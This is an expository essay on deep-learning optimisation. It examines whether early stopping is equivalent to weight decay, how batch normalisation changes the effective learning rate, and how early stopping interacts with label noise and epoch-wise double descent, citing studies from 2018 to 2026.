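The argument would fail even if the map were smoother. Near an equilibrium $W_0$, the linear system describes displacements from $W_0$, whereas the norm of the solution is the distance of $W_0$ from the origin. We therefore cannot tell from how trajectories approach $W_0$ whether a solution with a smaller norm exists.

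The second purpose fails because the theorem doesn't apply at $\lambda = 0$. Without the multiplier, $\dot V_k$ at $V_k(T_0)$ has a component $C(T_0) > 0$ along $V_k$, so this point is not an equilibrium. The exponential loss also has no minimum at any finite $\rho$ when the network separates the data.

Taking $\lambda$ very small does not avoid the problem. Under the flow $\dot x = -\lambda x$, $x$ goes to zero for every positive $\lambda$, and all these flows are conjugate. At $\lambda = 0$, $x$ keeps its starting value. Overparameterised regression behaves this way in the directions that the data leave undetermined.

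Poggio and colleagues also claimed that an L2 penalty on the weights, however small, makes the equilibria of a deep network hyperbolic. In 2019 Banburski and colleagues, largely the same group, gave a counterexample, a two-layer network with four weights and one training example:

$$L(w) = e^{-w_1w_2 - w_3w_4} + \lambda\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2 + w_4^2\big).$$

For $\lambda < 1/2$, the minima satisfy $w_1 = w_2$, $w_3 = w_4$ and $w_1^2 + w_3^2 = \log(1/2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.005$, they form a circle of radius 2.15 in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_3$. Moving around the circle does not change the loss, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and the equilibria are not hyperbolic. Banburski and colleagues write that this surprised them, and their numerical checks suggested that non-hyperbolic equilibria are typical of deep networks.

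### An exact match in one direction

The idea does work if the penalty acts on $\rho$ and there is only one direction. Keep the single example with margin 1 and add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\rho^2$ to its loss $e^{-\rho}$. As with weight decay on the scale $\gamma$, the penalised loss is lowest where

$$e^{-\rho} = \lambda\rho .$$

An unpenalised run stopped at time $T$ has $\rho = \log(1+T)$, so it ends at exactly the penalised solution for

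$$\lambda = \frac{1}{(1+T)\log(1+T)} .$$

Every stopping time has its own penalty, and a longer run corresponds to a weaker one:

| Stopping time $T$ | $\rho$ | Matching penalty on $\rho$ | Multiplier $C/2$ on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.038 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.0021 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.00014 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.000000072 | 0.0000069 |

The last column shows the multiplier from the 2018 argument. It is $\rho^2/2$ times the matching penalty, or about 24 times at $T = 1{,}000$. Using it as the penalty on $\rho$ would give a solution with $\rho = 4.2$ instead of 6.9.

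The usual rule for linear models, $\lambda = 1/T$, gives $\rho = 5.25$ at $T = 1{,}000$. The stopped solution is therefore 1.3 times as long as the penalised one, within the range of 0.59 to 3.41 that Wu and colleagues proved for smooth convex losses.

A second layer changes how fast the weights grow. For a single example and layers of equal norm, Poggio and colleagues found that the product $\rho$ of the layer norms grows faster than $\log t$ in a deep network, while each layer's norm grows more slowly. With two layers starting at norm 1, the equations above give a product of about 9.8 at $T = 1{,}000$ and a norm of 3.1 for each layer. Despite the added layer, an ordinary penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\rho_1^2 + \rho_2^2)$ still matches these norms exactly, now with $\lambda = e^{-\rho} \approx 0.000058$.

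### Why several directions break the match

Weights that minimise $L(w) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ satisfy $\nabla L(w) = -\lambda w$, so they lie on the same line as the loss gradient at $w$. Ji and colleagues use the same property for solutions with a bounded norm. Gradient flow started from zero instead gives weights equal to minus the integral of all past gradients. In one dimension, past and present gradients lie on the same line, and some $\lambda$ always makes the two solutions equal. In several dimensions, the gradient usually changes direction during training, and the integral includes the earlier gradients that pointed in other directions.

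In the earlier two-point example, with points $\pm(1,0)$ and $\pm(2,1)$, no single $\lambda$ reproduces both the length and the direction of the stopped weights. After plain gradient flow for a time of 1,000, the weights have length 6.25 and are still 4.2° from the maximum-margin direction. The penalised solution of the same length is only 0.11° from that direction. Another penalised solution is 4.2° from it, but has length 2.3.

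Early in training, the point $(2,1)$ raises the second coordinate of the weights to about 0.46, and plain gradient flow never removes this contribution. The penalised solution depends only on the gradients at its own position, where $(2,1)$ has little effect. As training continues, the two solutions converge in direction, but the distance between them does not go to zero.

Weight normalisation turns the direction of the weights $\rho^2$ times as fast, which brings the training path much closer to the penalised solutions. The direction stops changing where the gradient is parallel to the weights, a condition the penalised solution also satisfies. If the direction turns quickly enough compared with the growth of $\rho$, it closely follows the direction of the penalised solutions as their length increases.

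In the two-point example, when $\rho$ starts at about 1, the weight-normalised direction is approximately 0.13° from the maximum-margin direction at a time of 1,000. The penalised solution of the same length is 0.11° from it. Stopping the weight-normalised flow therefore gives nearly the same classifier as a suitable penalty on $\rho$. This approximate calculation, for one small dataset, supports the intuition behind the 2018 argument, but in a different way.

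It would be harder to extend to deep networks, where the direction can have several resting points at the same $\rho$. Training might then follow a resting point that is not the best penalised solution.

### From early stopping to explicit weight decay

Banburski and colleagues' 2019 paper, which they presented as a replacement for the earlier versions of the theory, has no section on early stopping. They kept the Lagrange multipliers but noted that these tend to zero as training continues. They also described a separate penalty in the equation for $\rho$ that stops $\rho$ from growing beyond a maximum $\rho_{\max}$.

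With one example of margin 1, that equation becomes $\dot\rho = e^{-\rho} - \lambda\rho$. For $\lambda = 0.00014$, $\rho$ converges to a $\rho_{\max}$ of about 6.9, which the unpenalised flow passes at $T = 1{,}000$. The penalty now acts on the variable that grows, but Banburski and colleagues did not use it to derive an equivalence with early stopping.

Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, turned to the squared loss. The loss on example $n$ is $(\rho f_n - y_n)^2$, where $f_n$ is now the normalised output without the label. They added a multiplier $\nu$ on the squared norm of each $V_k$, and assumed that it captures the main effect of batch or weight normalisation. A separate penalty, $\lambda\rho^2$, represents weight decay. Holding each $V_k$ at unit norm requires

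$$\nu = \sum_n \rho f_n\,(y_n - \rho f_n),$$

which can have either sign. For one example with $f = y = 1$, $\nu$ is 0.25 at $\rho = 0.5$, zero at the perfect fit $\rho = 1$, and $-2$ at $\rho = 2$. Poggio and Liao therefore distinguish the multiplier from an ordinary regularisation term. For the exponential loss, they still describe it as a positive regularisation parameter that vanishes with time.

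They call batch normalisation without weight decay singular. When $\lambda = 0$ and the network fits every example, every residual $\rho f_n - y_n$ is zero. The gradient for $V_k$ contains these residuals as factors, so it vanishes whether or not $V_k$ meets the normalisation condition. Any positive $\lambda$ changes this, because $\rho$ then settles at

$$\rho_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\sum_n y_nf_n}{\lambda + \sum_n f_n^2},$$

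slightly below the value for a perfect fit. The small residuals that remain continue to act on $V_k$. For a direction that could fit the data perfectly, the lowest penalised loss is about $\lambda\rho^2$, so even a tiny $\lambda$ favours the fit with the smallest $\rho$.

Poggio and Liao trained small networks to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, starting from weights of different norms. The outcome was fairly independent of the starting norm when they used both batch normalisation and weight decay. Without weight decay, it depended strongly on the starting norm, with or without batch normalisation. They concluded that normalised networks need explicit weight decay, although starting from very small weights can also lead to large-margin solutions.

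Assuming that a multiplier can stand in for batch normalisation affects this conclusion. In overparameterised linear regression with weight normalisation, the remaining residuals shrink the component of $V$ outside the span of the inputs, at a rate proportional to $\lambda\rho^2$. With batch normalisation, that component keeps its share of the weight vector under gradient flow, with or without decay, so no choice of stopping time or $\lambda$ removes it unless the steps are finite.

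## What does the stopping time control in a batch-normalised network?

Early stopping regularises a linear model largely by limiting the length of its weight vector. It cannot work that way on scale-invariant weights, because their length has no effect on the output. Training changes a batch-normalised classifier's output by changing the directions of the scale-invariant weights and the overall scale of the output, which depends on the last layer and the scales $\gamma$ that feed it. Early stopping limits both changes, but they happen at different speeds.

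### The output scale

Suppose the directions in a two-class network have stopped changing and only its output scale $a$ is still growing. If every training example has margin 1, gradient flow on the exponential loss gives $a \approx \log(1+\eta T)$ after $T$ steps starting from $a = 0$, as in the one-example model of the previous section.

On new data, let the margin be 1 for 90% of examples and $-1$ for the rest. The error rate is then 10% at every scale, but the expected logistic loss is

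$$0.9\log(1+e^{-a}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{a}),$$

which has its minimum of 0.33 at $a = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, training gets there after 80 steps. After 4,000 steps the scale is 6.0 and the loss is 0.60, although no prediction has changed class. Someone who monitors the test loss would stop at step 80, while someone who monitors the error rate would see no reason to stop at all. Dividing the finished network's outputs by a suitable constant would repair the loss just as well as stopping.

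### Effective time

The output scale depends on $\eta T$, the sum of the ordinary learning rates. For the directions, the corresponding quantity is the effective time, the sum of the effective learning rates:

$$s_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2}.$$

If the steps are small and the other parameters stay fixed, full-batch gradient descent moves the direction of the weights along the gradient flow of the loss on the unit sphere, and $s_T$ is how long it has followed that flow.

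We can calculate $s_T$ if we assume, as for the growth law, that the gradient on the unit sphere has a constant size $G$. Each step adds $\eta^2G^2/\|w_t\|^2$ to the squared length, which is $\eta G^2$ times the effective learning rate of that step. Adding up the steps and using the growth law for $\|w_T\|$,

$$s_T = \frac{\|w_T\|^2 - \|w_0\|^2}{\eta G^2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\|w_0\|^4 + 2\eta^2G^2T} - \|w_0\|^2}{\eta G^2}.$$

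With $G = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting length of 1, the weights are three times as long after 4,000 steps, so the effective time is $(9-1)/0.1 = 80$. If the length had stayed at 1, the effective time would be 400. The table gives the effective time for other settings with the same $G$ and starting length. The last column uses the approach to equilibrium under weight decay.

| Steps | $\eta = 0.01$ | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0.1$, fixed length | $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ |
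|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 13 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4,000 | 34 | 80 | 88 | 400 | 86 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 273 | 282 | 4,000 | 460 |
| 400,000 | 800 | 884 | 893 | 40,000 | 4,060 |

Without weight decay, the effective time after $T$ steps approaches $\sqrt{2T}/G$ for any learning rate. Doubling the effective time therefore takes four times as many steps, but it never stops growing, so this slowdown cannot replace a stopping rule.

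The slowdown also preserves some of the random initial weights. If the gradients were pure noise, the sum of the steps would be nearly perpendicular to $w_0$ in a high-dimensional space, and the cosine of the angle between $w_T$ and $w_0$ would be about $\|w_0\|/\|w_T\|$. After 4,000 steps in our example, this cosine is $1/3$, an angle of 71°. If the weights had a fixed length, each step would turn them by 5.7° and the cosine would be practically zero.

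The calculation fails once the gradients become small, as they can when a network fits its training data. The length of the weights then levels off and the effective time grows in proportion to $T$ again, but the small gradients barely change the weights' directions, so effective time does not measure how far those directions have moved.

### Stopping and learning-rate cuts under weight decay

With weight decay, the effective learning rate settles after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 20,000 in the last column of the table. From then on, the effective time grows by about 0.01 per step.

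If the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture holds, the distribution of the network's outputs has also settled by then. Stopping at step 80,000 instead of step 40,000 gives another draw from the same distribution, and choosing the best checkpoint mostly selects a favourable random fluctuation. Li, Lyu and Arora found that averaging the weights of two networks from the same run improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2%, so the fluctuations do reduce accuracy.

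Lowering the learning rate has a larger effect than stopping, although the effective learning rate slowly recovers part of its loss after each cut. If we cut $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 at equilibrium, with $\lambda = 0.0005$ and constant $G$, the effective rate then rises by 9% in the first 10,000 steps, or about 26 epochs of CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 128. After 100,000 steps it has more than doubled.

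Li, Lyu and Arora use this delay to explain why people usually stop soon after the last cut, when accuracy is best. At first the low effective rate lets the network settle into a local basin. Later the rate rises, the noise returns and performance gets worse. Stopping soon after the cut is early compared with $1/(\eta\lambda)$, now 200,000 steps, and preserves the cut's benefit. As an alternative, they describe switching off weight decay at the final cut and training until the loss reaches zero, since the effective rate cannot climb back without decay.

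### Test loss and test error in the 2018 experiments

Poggio and colleagues found that loss and error can behave differently, as in the output-scale example, but they varied the network's size instead of the training time. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs with the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, and used no data augmentation or regularisation. As they widened the layers well beyond the point where the network had more parameters than training examples, the test loss increased but the test classification error did not.

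They attributed the difference to classification error being robust when the data have little noise near the class boundary, and noted that the loss function exaggerates overfitting. The output scale may also contribute, since a wider network can fit the training set sooner and then has more time to become overconfident. They expected the same pattern with early stopping, where a finite stopping time could give the best loss even if the classification error showed no overfitting. These experiments do not test that directly, because every network trained for the same number of epochs.

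In a second experiment, they trained a similar network with full-batch gradient descent until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 epochs. Then, every 100 epochs until epoch 7,500, they added Gaussian noise to each layer's weights, with a standard deviation a quarter of that of the layer's weights. A control run had no perturbations. After each perturbation, gradient descent brought the training loss back to its earlier level, but the test loss and the norm of the weights rose further each time.

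The same can happen in linear regression, because noise accumulates in the directions that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Poggio and colleagues showed this with polynomial regression on nine training points.

How to interpret the deep network's result depends on whether the network had batch normalisation. Poggio and colleagues write that they kept it for several figures to reach zero training error quickly, but they do not list which. Without batch normalisation, longer weights increase the output scale, which alone could raise the test loss. With it, each perturbation would turn the scale-invariant weights by about 14°, and their extra length would not change the output. The rise in test loss would then have to come from the change in the weights' directions or from the last layer.

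### Noisy labels and double descent over epochs

Early stopping has a clearer purpose when some training labels are wrong, because it can end training before the model memorises them. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes how this memorisation happens in linear models and networks. Correct labels share a pattern, so their gradients reinforce each other and dominate at first. As the model fits those labels, their gradients shrink and the gradients from the wrong labels begin to dominate. In high dimensions, the model has enough other directions to memorise the wrong labels.

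Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error can fall, rise and then fall again during training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. They conjectured that training time controls a network's effective complexity. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) instead attributes the pattern to different parts of a model learning at different speeds, each with its own trade-off between bias and variance. Two U-shaped error curves with minima at different epochs can add up to a double descent. The paper shows the pattern in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, where stopping at the best epoch was critical. It also reports double descent in models too small to fit their training data.

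Whether early stopping lowers the test error depends on the amount of label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) compared networks of several widths, with ten random seeds per setting. With clean labels, the test error fell throughout training at every width. In the wider networks, a second descent appeared at 2.5% label noise, and at intermediate noise levels the lowest error came at the end of training. At 10% noise, the first minimum was lower than the second, so early stopping did better.

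Kodryan and colleagues provide evidence that the second descent requires neither a slowdown in how the weight directions change nor growth in the output scale. They added label noise to their fixed-length experiments, where the effective learning rate was constant and the frozen last layer could not increase the output scale. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the test error and sharpness both still showed double descent, peaking at about the same time. Weaker peaks appeared without label noise.

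More recent work also separates parts of the network that learn at different speeds. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, proposes a plausible mechanism for double descent based on the theory of systems in which some variables change much faster than others. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates the network's internal features from its last layer by training a new linear classifier on the features. With noisy labels, this classifier was more accurate on clean labels than the network, so the last layer was using the features poorly. As test accuracy fell, other measures indicated that the features were also getting worse. As test accuracy recovered, the noisy labels dominated the updates to the last layer. Removing the label noise removed the double descent and these signs.

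If the parts of a network deteriorate at different times, a single stopping time is a compromise. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the early layers for relatively many epochs, then froze them and trained the later layers for fewer. This gave better and more stable results than ordinary early stopping. In a normalised network without weight decay, layers trained for the same number of epochs can also differ in effective time, because their weights grow at different rates.

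Stopping can also change how test error depends on model size. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), using the epoch with the best test-set performance removed the peak in error near the size at which a model can just fit its training set, but only for small datasets. The peak disappeared for a three-layer network trained on 3,000 events but remained for a 16-layer network trained on 150,000 events. These networks differed in depth as well as dataset size, and choosing the epoch by test-set performance makes stopping look better than it would in practice.

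### Deep networks that gain little from stopping

The usual advice to stop training before a network memorises wrong labels may not apply to large, deep networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,600 correctly labelled images. They added 1,400 pictures of cars with random cat or dog labels, which a network can only memorise, and measured the error on new images of cats and dogs during training.

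The main runs used the squared loss, a constant learning rate and no weight decay for 1,500 epochs, with about 30 random seeds for each network. In a two-layer network, and in one with frozen random features, the test error eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. The larger four- and six-layer networks and the residual networks reached their lowest test error after memorising every car, and their error rose very little after that. The pattern was similar with other optimisers and batch sizes. It also largely held when cats and dogs were given the random labels instead, although some architectures then had a visible gap between their best and final test errors.

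These results do not show that normalisation removes the need to stop early, because all the deeper networks had batch normalisation and none of the shallow ones did, so its effect cannot be separated from that of depth. The growth law also suggests that the weight directions change more slowly as runs like these go on. Under its assumptions, the second half of training adds only about 40% to the effective time.

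A second set of runs used the logistic loss, data augmentation and a learning rate that fell from 0.05 to 0.0005 by epoch 400. All the networks memorised the cars, and the test error then plateaued, up to epoch 2,000 for most of them. The training loss kept falling because the margins kept growing, as we would expect if the output scale was still increasing. But the last 1,600 epochs used only 1% of the peak learning rate. I estimate from the schedule that their learning rates add up to about 8% of the total for the first 400 epochs, so the long plateau is weaker evidence than the number of epochs suggests.

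 Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a kernel model, in which they could work out exactly when stopping helps. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. With many examples in many dimensions, the kernel acts like a linear kernel plus a constant multiple of the identity matrix, and $b$ is the size of the second part relative to the first. When training has converged, the model fits every label, but it has learned only a fraction

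$$\frac{s}{s+b}$$

of the component of the linear rule with eigenvalue $s$. This is the fraction that ridge regression with penalty $b$ would learn. The identity part memorises the remaining label information without much effect on new inputs.

Stopping early helps only if this built-in penalty is too weak, which means that

$$b < \frac{1-a^2}{a^2}, \qquad a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} .$$

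The threshold is 1.45 for 20% random labels and 5.3 for 50%. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained to convergence, has a lower test error than any kernel in the family stopped at any finite time. Enough regularisation from another source removes the need to stop early, as the best ridge penalty does in linear regression. The model has fixed features and no normalisation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks might learn features with a similar effect.

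### Does batch normalisation speed up memorisation?

Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, trained LeNet, DenseNet and three ResNets with and without batch normalisation on four image datasets in which some labels were wrong. The networks with batch normalisation fitted more of the wrong labels in every comparison. In a LeNet trained with 5% of labels corrupted, the loss on those examples also fell towards zero much faster with batch normalisation. The difference remained when they compared checkpoints with the same amount of training, the same test loss or similar accuracy.

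These comparisons measure how much the networks memorise and don't show when their test error is lowest. The best stopping epoch might come sooner if memorisation starts sooner, but batch normalisation also speeds up the learning of correct labels.

To explain the effect, Doan and colleagues calculated how much one gradient step increases the margin of a single outlier when the network already fits the other examples. Batch normalisation multiplies this increase by $(\gamma/\sigma)^2$ and by a geometric factor that is close to 1 for large batches. The outlier also pushes $\gamma$ up. If $\sigma$ stays constant, $\gamma^3$ grows in proportion to the margin, and the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps $n$. So $\gamma$ grows as $(\log n)^{1/3}$, or by at most about 26% between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps.

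However, $\sigma$ is proportional to the length of $w$ for a given direction, so $\eta(\gamma/\sigma)^2$ contains the effective learning rate as a factor. While the weights are lengthening, the amplification can shrink even if $\gamma$ grows. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma/\sigma$ depends partly on the arbitrary length of the weights.

The proposed remedy, a penalty on $\log(\gamma/\sigma)^2$, cut memorisation of the wrong labels from 100% to nearly zero while accuracy on the other examples stayed close to 100%. A network can lower this penalty without changing its outputs by lengthening its scale-invariant weights. If the gradient of the penalty passes through $\sigma$, the squared length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the effective time grows only logarithmically. The penalty may therefore work partly by slowing changes in the weights' directions, with an effect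 much like that of early stopping.

### When the directions slow down too much

A falling effective learning rate may protect a network from overtraining in a single run, but it becomes a handicap if the network has to keep learning new tasks. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then drew new random labels and continued, 500 times in all. With layer normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and the network did worse on later tasks. Rescaling the weights to their initial length after each task kept performance at the level of a new network. Rescaling doesn't change the function a scale-invariant network computes, so the fall in effective learning rate must have been a major cause of the decline.

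Under the $\sqrt T$ law, if all tasks take equally long and the starting length is negligible, the 500th task would receive $\sqrt{500} - \sqrt{499} \approx 0.022$ times the effective time of the first. The same ratio holds for optimisers whose steps have a fixed size and are perpendicular to the weights.

Lyle and colleagues then trained Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent, on a sequence of ten Atari games, with 20 million frames for each, and repeated the sequence once. An agent with layer normalisation and fixed weight lengths learned about as well in the second round as a newly initialised network, while the standard agent did poorly on every game. They restarted the learning-rate schedule at each new game for both agents.

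On single games, however, holding the effective learning rate constant often made the agent worse, because the growing weights had been providing a useful learning-rate decay. When Lyle and colleagues replaced this with an explicit linear decay, the agent with fixed-length weights did better across 57 games than the standard agent, with or without layer normalisation. Lowering the effective learning rate at the right pace therefore helps, but weight growth does not necessarily lower it at that pace.

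### Measuring the best stopping time

An experiment that changes only the normalisation and records the best stopping epoch still seems to be missing. It would train one architecture on the same data, with and without label noise, in four versions:

- batch normalisation, with weight lengths free to grow;
- batch normalisation, with fixed lengths and a constant learning rate;
- batch normalisation, with fixed lengths and a learning rate for each filter that copies the effective rate recorded in the first version;
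- no normalisation.

For each version, the experimenters would choose the best epoch on a validation set and measure the error and loss on separate test data. They would also measure the loss after adjusting the output scale on the validation set. If this adjustment moves the best epoch for the loss close to the best epoch for the error, the original gap between them came mainly from overconfidence.

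If effective time determines when the directions start to overfit, the first two versions should do best at similar effective times but after different numbers of steps. The third should match the first in both effective time and number of steps. A higher effective learning rate also adds noise, so the comparison would need several learning rates and many random seeds. The unnormalised network has no effective time in this sense, but its best epoch would show whether normalisation changes how much stopping helps at a given depth.
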